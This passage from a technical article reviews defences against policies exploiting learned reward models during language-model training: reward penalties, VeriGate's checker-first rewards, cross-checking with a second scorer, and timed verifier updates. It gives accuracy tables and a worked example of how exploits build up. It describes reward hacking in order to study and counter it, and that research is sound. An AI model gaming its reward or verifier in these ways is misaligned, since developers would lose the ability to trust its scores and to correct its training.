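Without the penalty, the reward model's accuracy under best-of-n on grade-school problems peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. The penalty worked less well on a set of varied reasoning tasks, where accuracy still dropped from 18.5% to 11.0%. Without the penalty, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

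No policy was trained on the penalised score. A policy trained on it could learn exploits that look ordinary, and the penalty could also discourage new correct solutions. Developers would probably need to retrain the small network as the policy changes.

### Letting a trusted check decide first

When problems have answer keys, developers can use a learned score only where the key gives no guidance. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a rule-based checker grades them. If some are right and some wrong, the reward comes only from the checker's grades. If all are wrong, their grades are the same, so the step scores provide the reward.

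Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, compared with the average for that problem. Raising every solution's step credits by the same amount doesn't change the comparison, so a habit that does this isn't rewarded. Longer solutions may still have an advantage. If every step scores 0.8, the average credit per step is 1.6 in a three-step solution and 2.4 in a five-step one.

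The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after training.

| Reward | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Learned score only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Learned score, only when all solutions fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

When the checker took priority over the learned score, adding the learned score did little harm but brought little benefit on these two tests. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 20% across six benchmarks, but it comes mostly from two of the other four. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the learned score alone did almost no harm.

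The learned score also has a lot of influence for a fallback. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt at 46% of the problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. A biased step score could still mislead the policy on these problems. VeriGate needs an answer key for every training problem, so it can't help with essays or proofs.

A second learned scorer can help detect exploitation on these hard problems. The policy trained on the learned score alone received an average score of 0.51 from the process reward model used in its training, but 0.03 from another one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two models. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time, so the closer agreement between the two scores didn't lead to more correct answers.

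### Does delaying exploitation solve anything?

One objection is that most of these measures leave the incentive to exploit the verifier in place. If an exploit still scores higher than a correct solution, stronger optimisation will eventually favour it. In the worked example, making exploits rarer or reducing their score advantage only postpones the point where they overtake good solutions. A KL penalty has the same weakness. Ensembles may also leave a policy with only the exploits that every verifier misses, which are the hardest to detect.

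A verifier only has to last until its next update. Suppose that k rises by 10 a day in the worked example. By about day 4, accuracy has fallen 5 points from its peak, and on day 7, at k = 71, exploits overtake good solutions. Developers who notice the fall at once have three days to label new solutions and retrain the verifier before exploits take over. If an ensemble halves the exploits' advantage, the same fall appears on day 8 and exploits overtake good solutions on day 14, so developers have six days. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the policy collapsed only when the critic was frozen, which supports the case for regular updates.

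Delaying over-optimisation also helps the next verifier. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, training went better when it started with fewer exploits, and stopping early leaves the policy with fewer exploits when training resumes.

But suppressing exploits too well can weaken retraining. In the example, 1,000 labelled rollouts would contain about one exploit at the start and nearly 60 by day 4, when exploits make up about 6% of solutions. A pessimistic score that kept exploits as rare as they were at the start would protect the policy, but the next verifier would have almost none to learn from unless developers also trained a separate policy to search for them.

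Frequent verifier updates are most likely to help when labels arrive quickly and are independent of the verifier. If experts need weeks to grade solutions, developers may have to pause training while they wait. If the labels share the verifier's errors, updating the verifier more often won't help. No later update can correct the last policy in a project, so developers have to stop its training before it over-optimises the verifier's score and test it on new labelled problems before anyone uses it.
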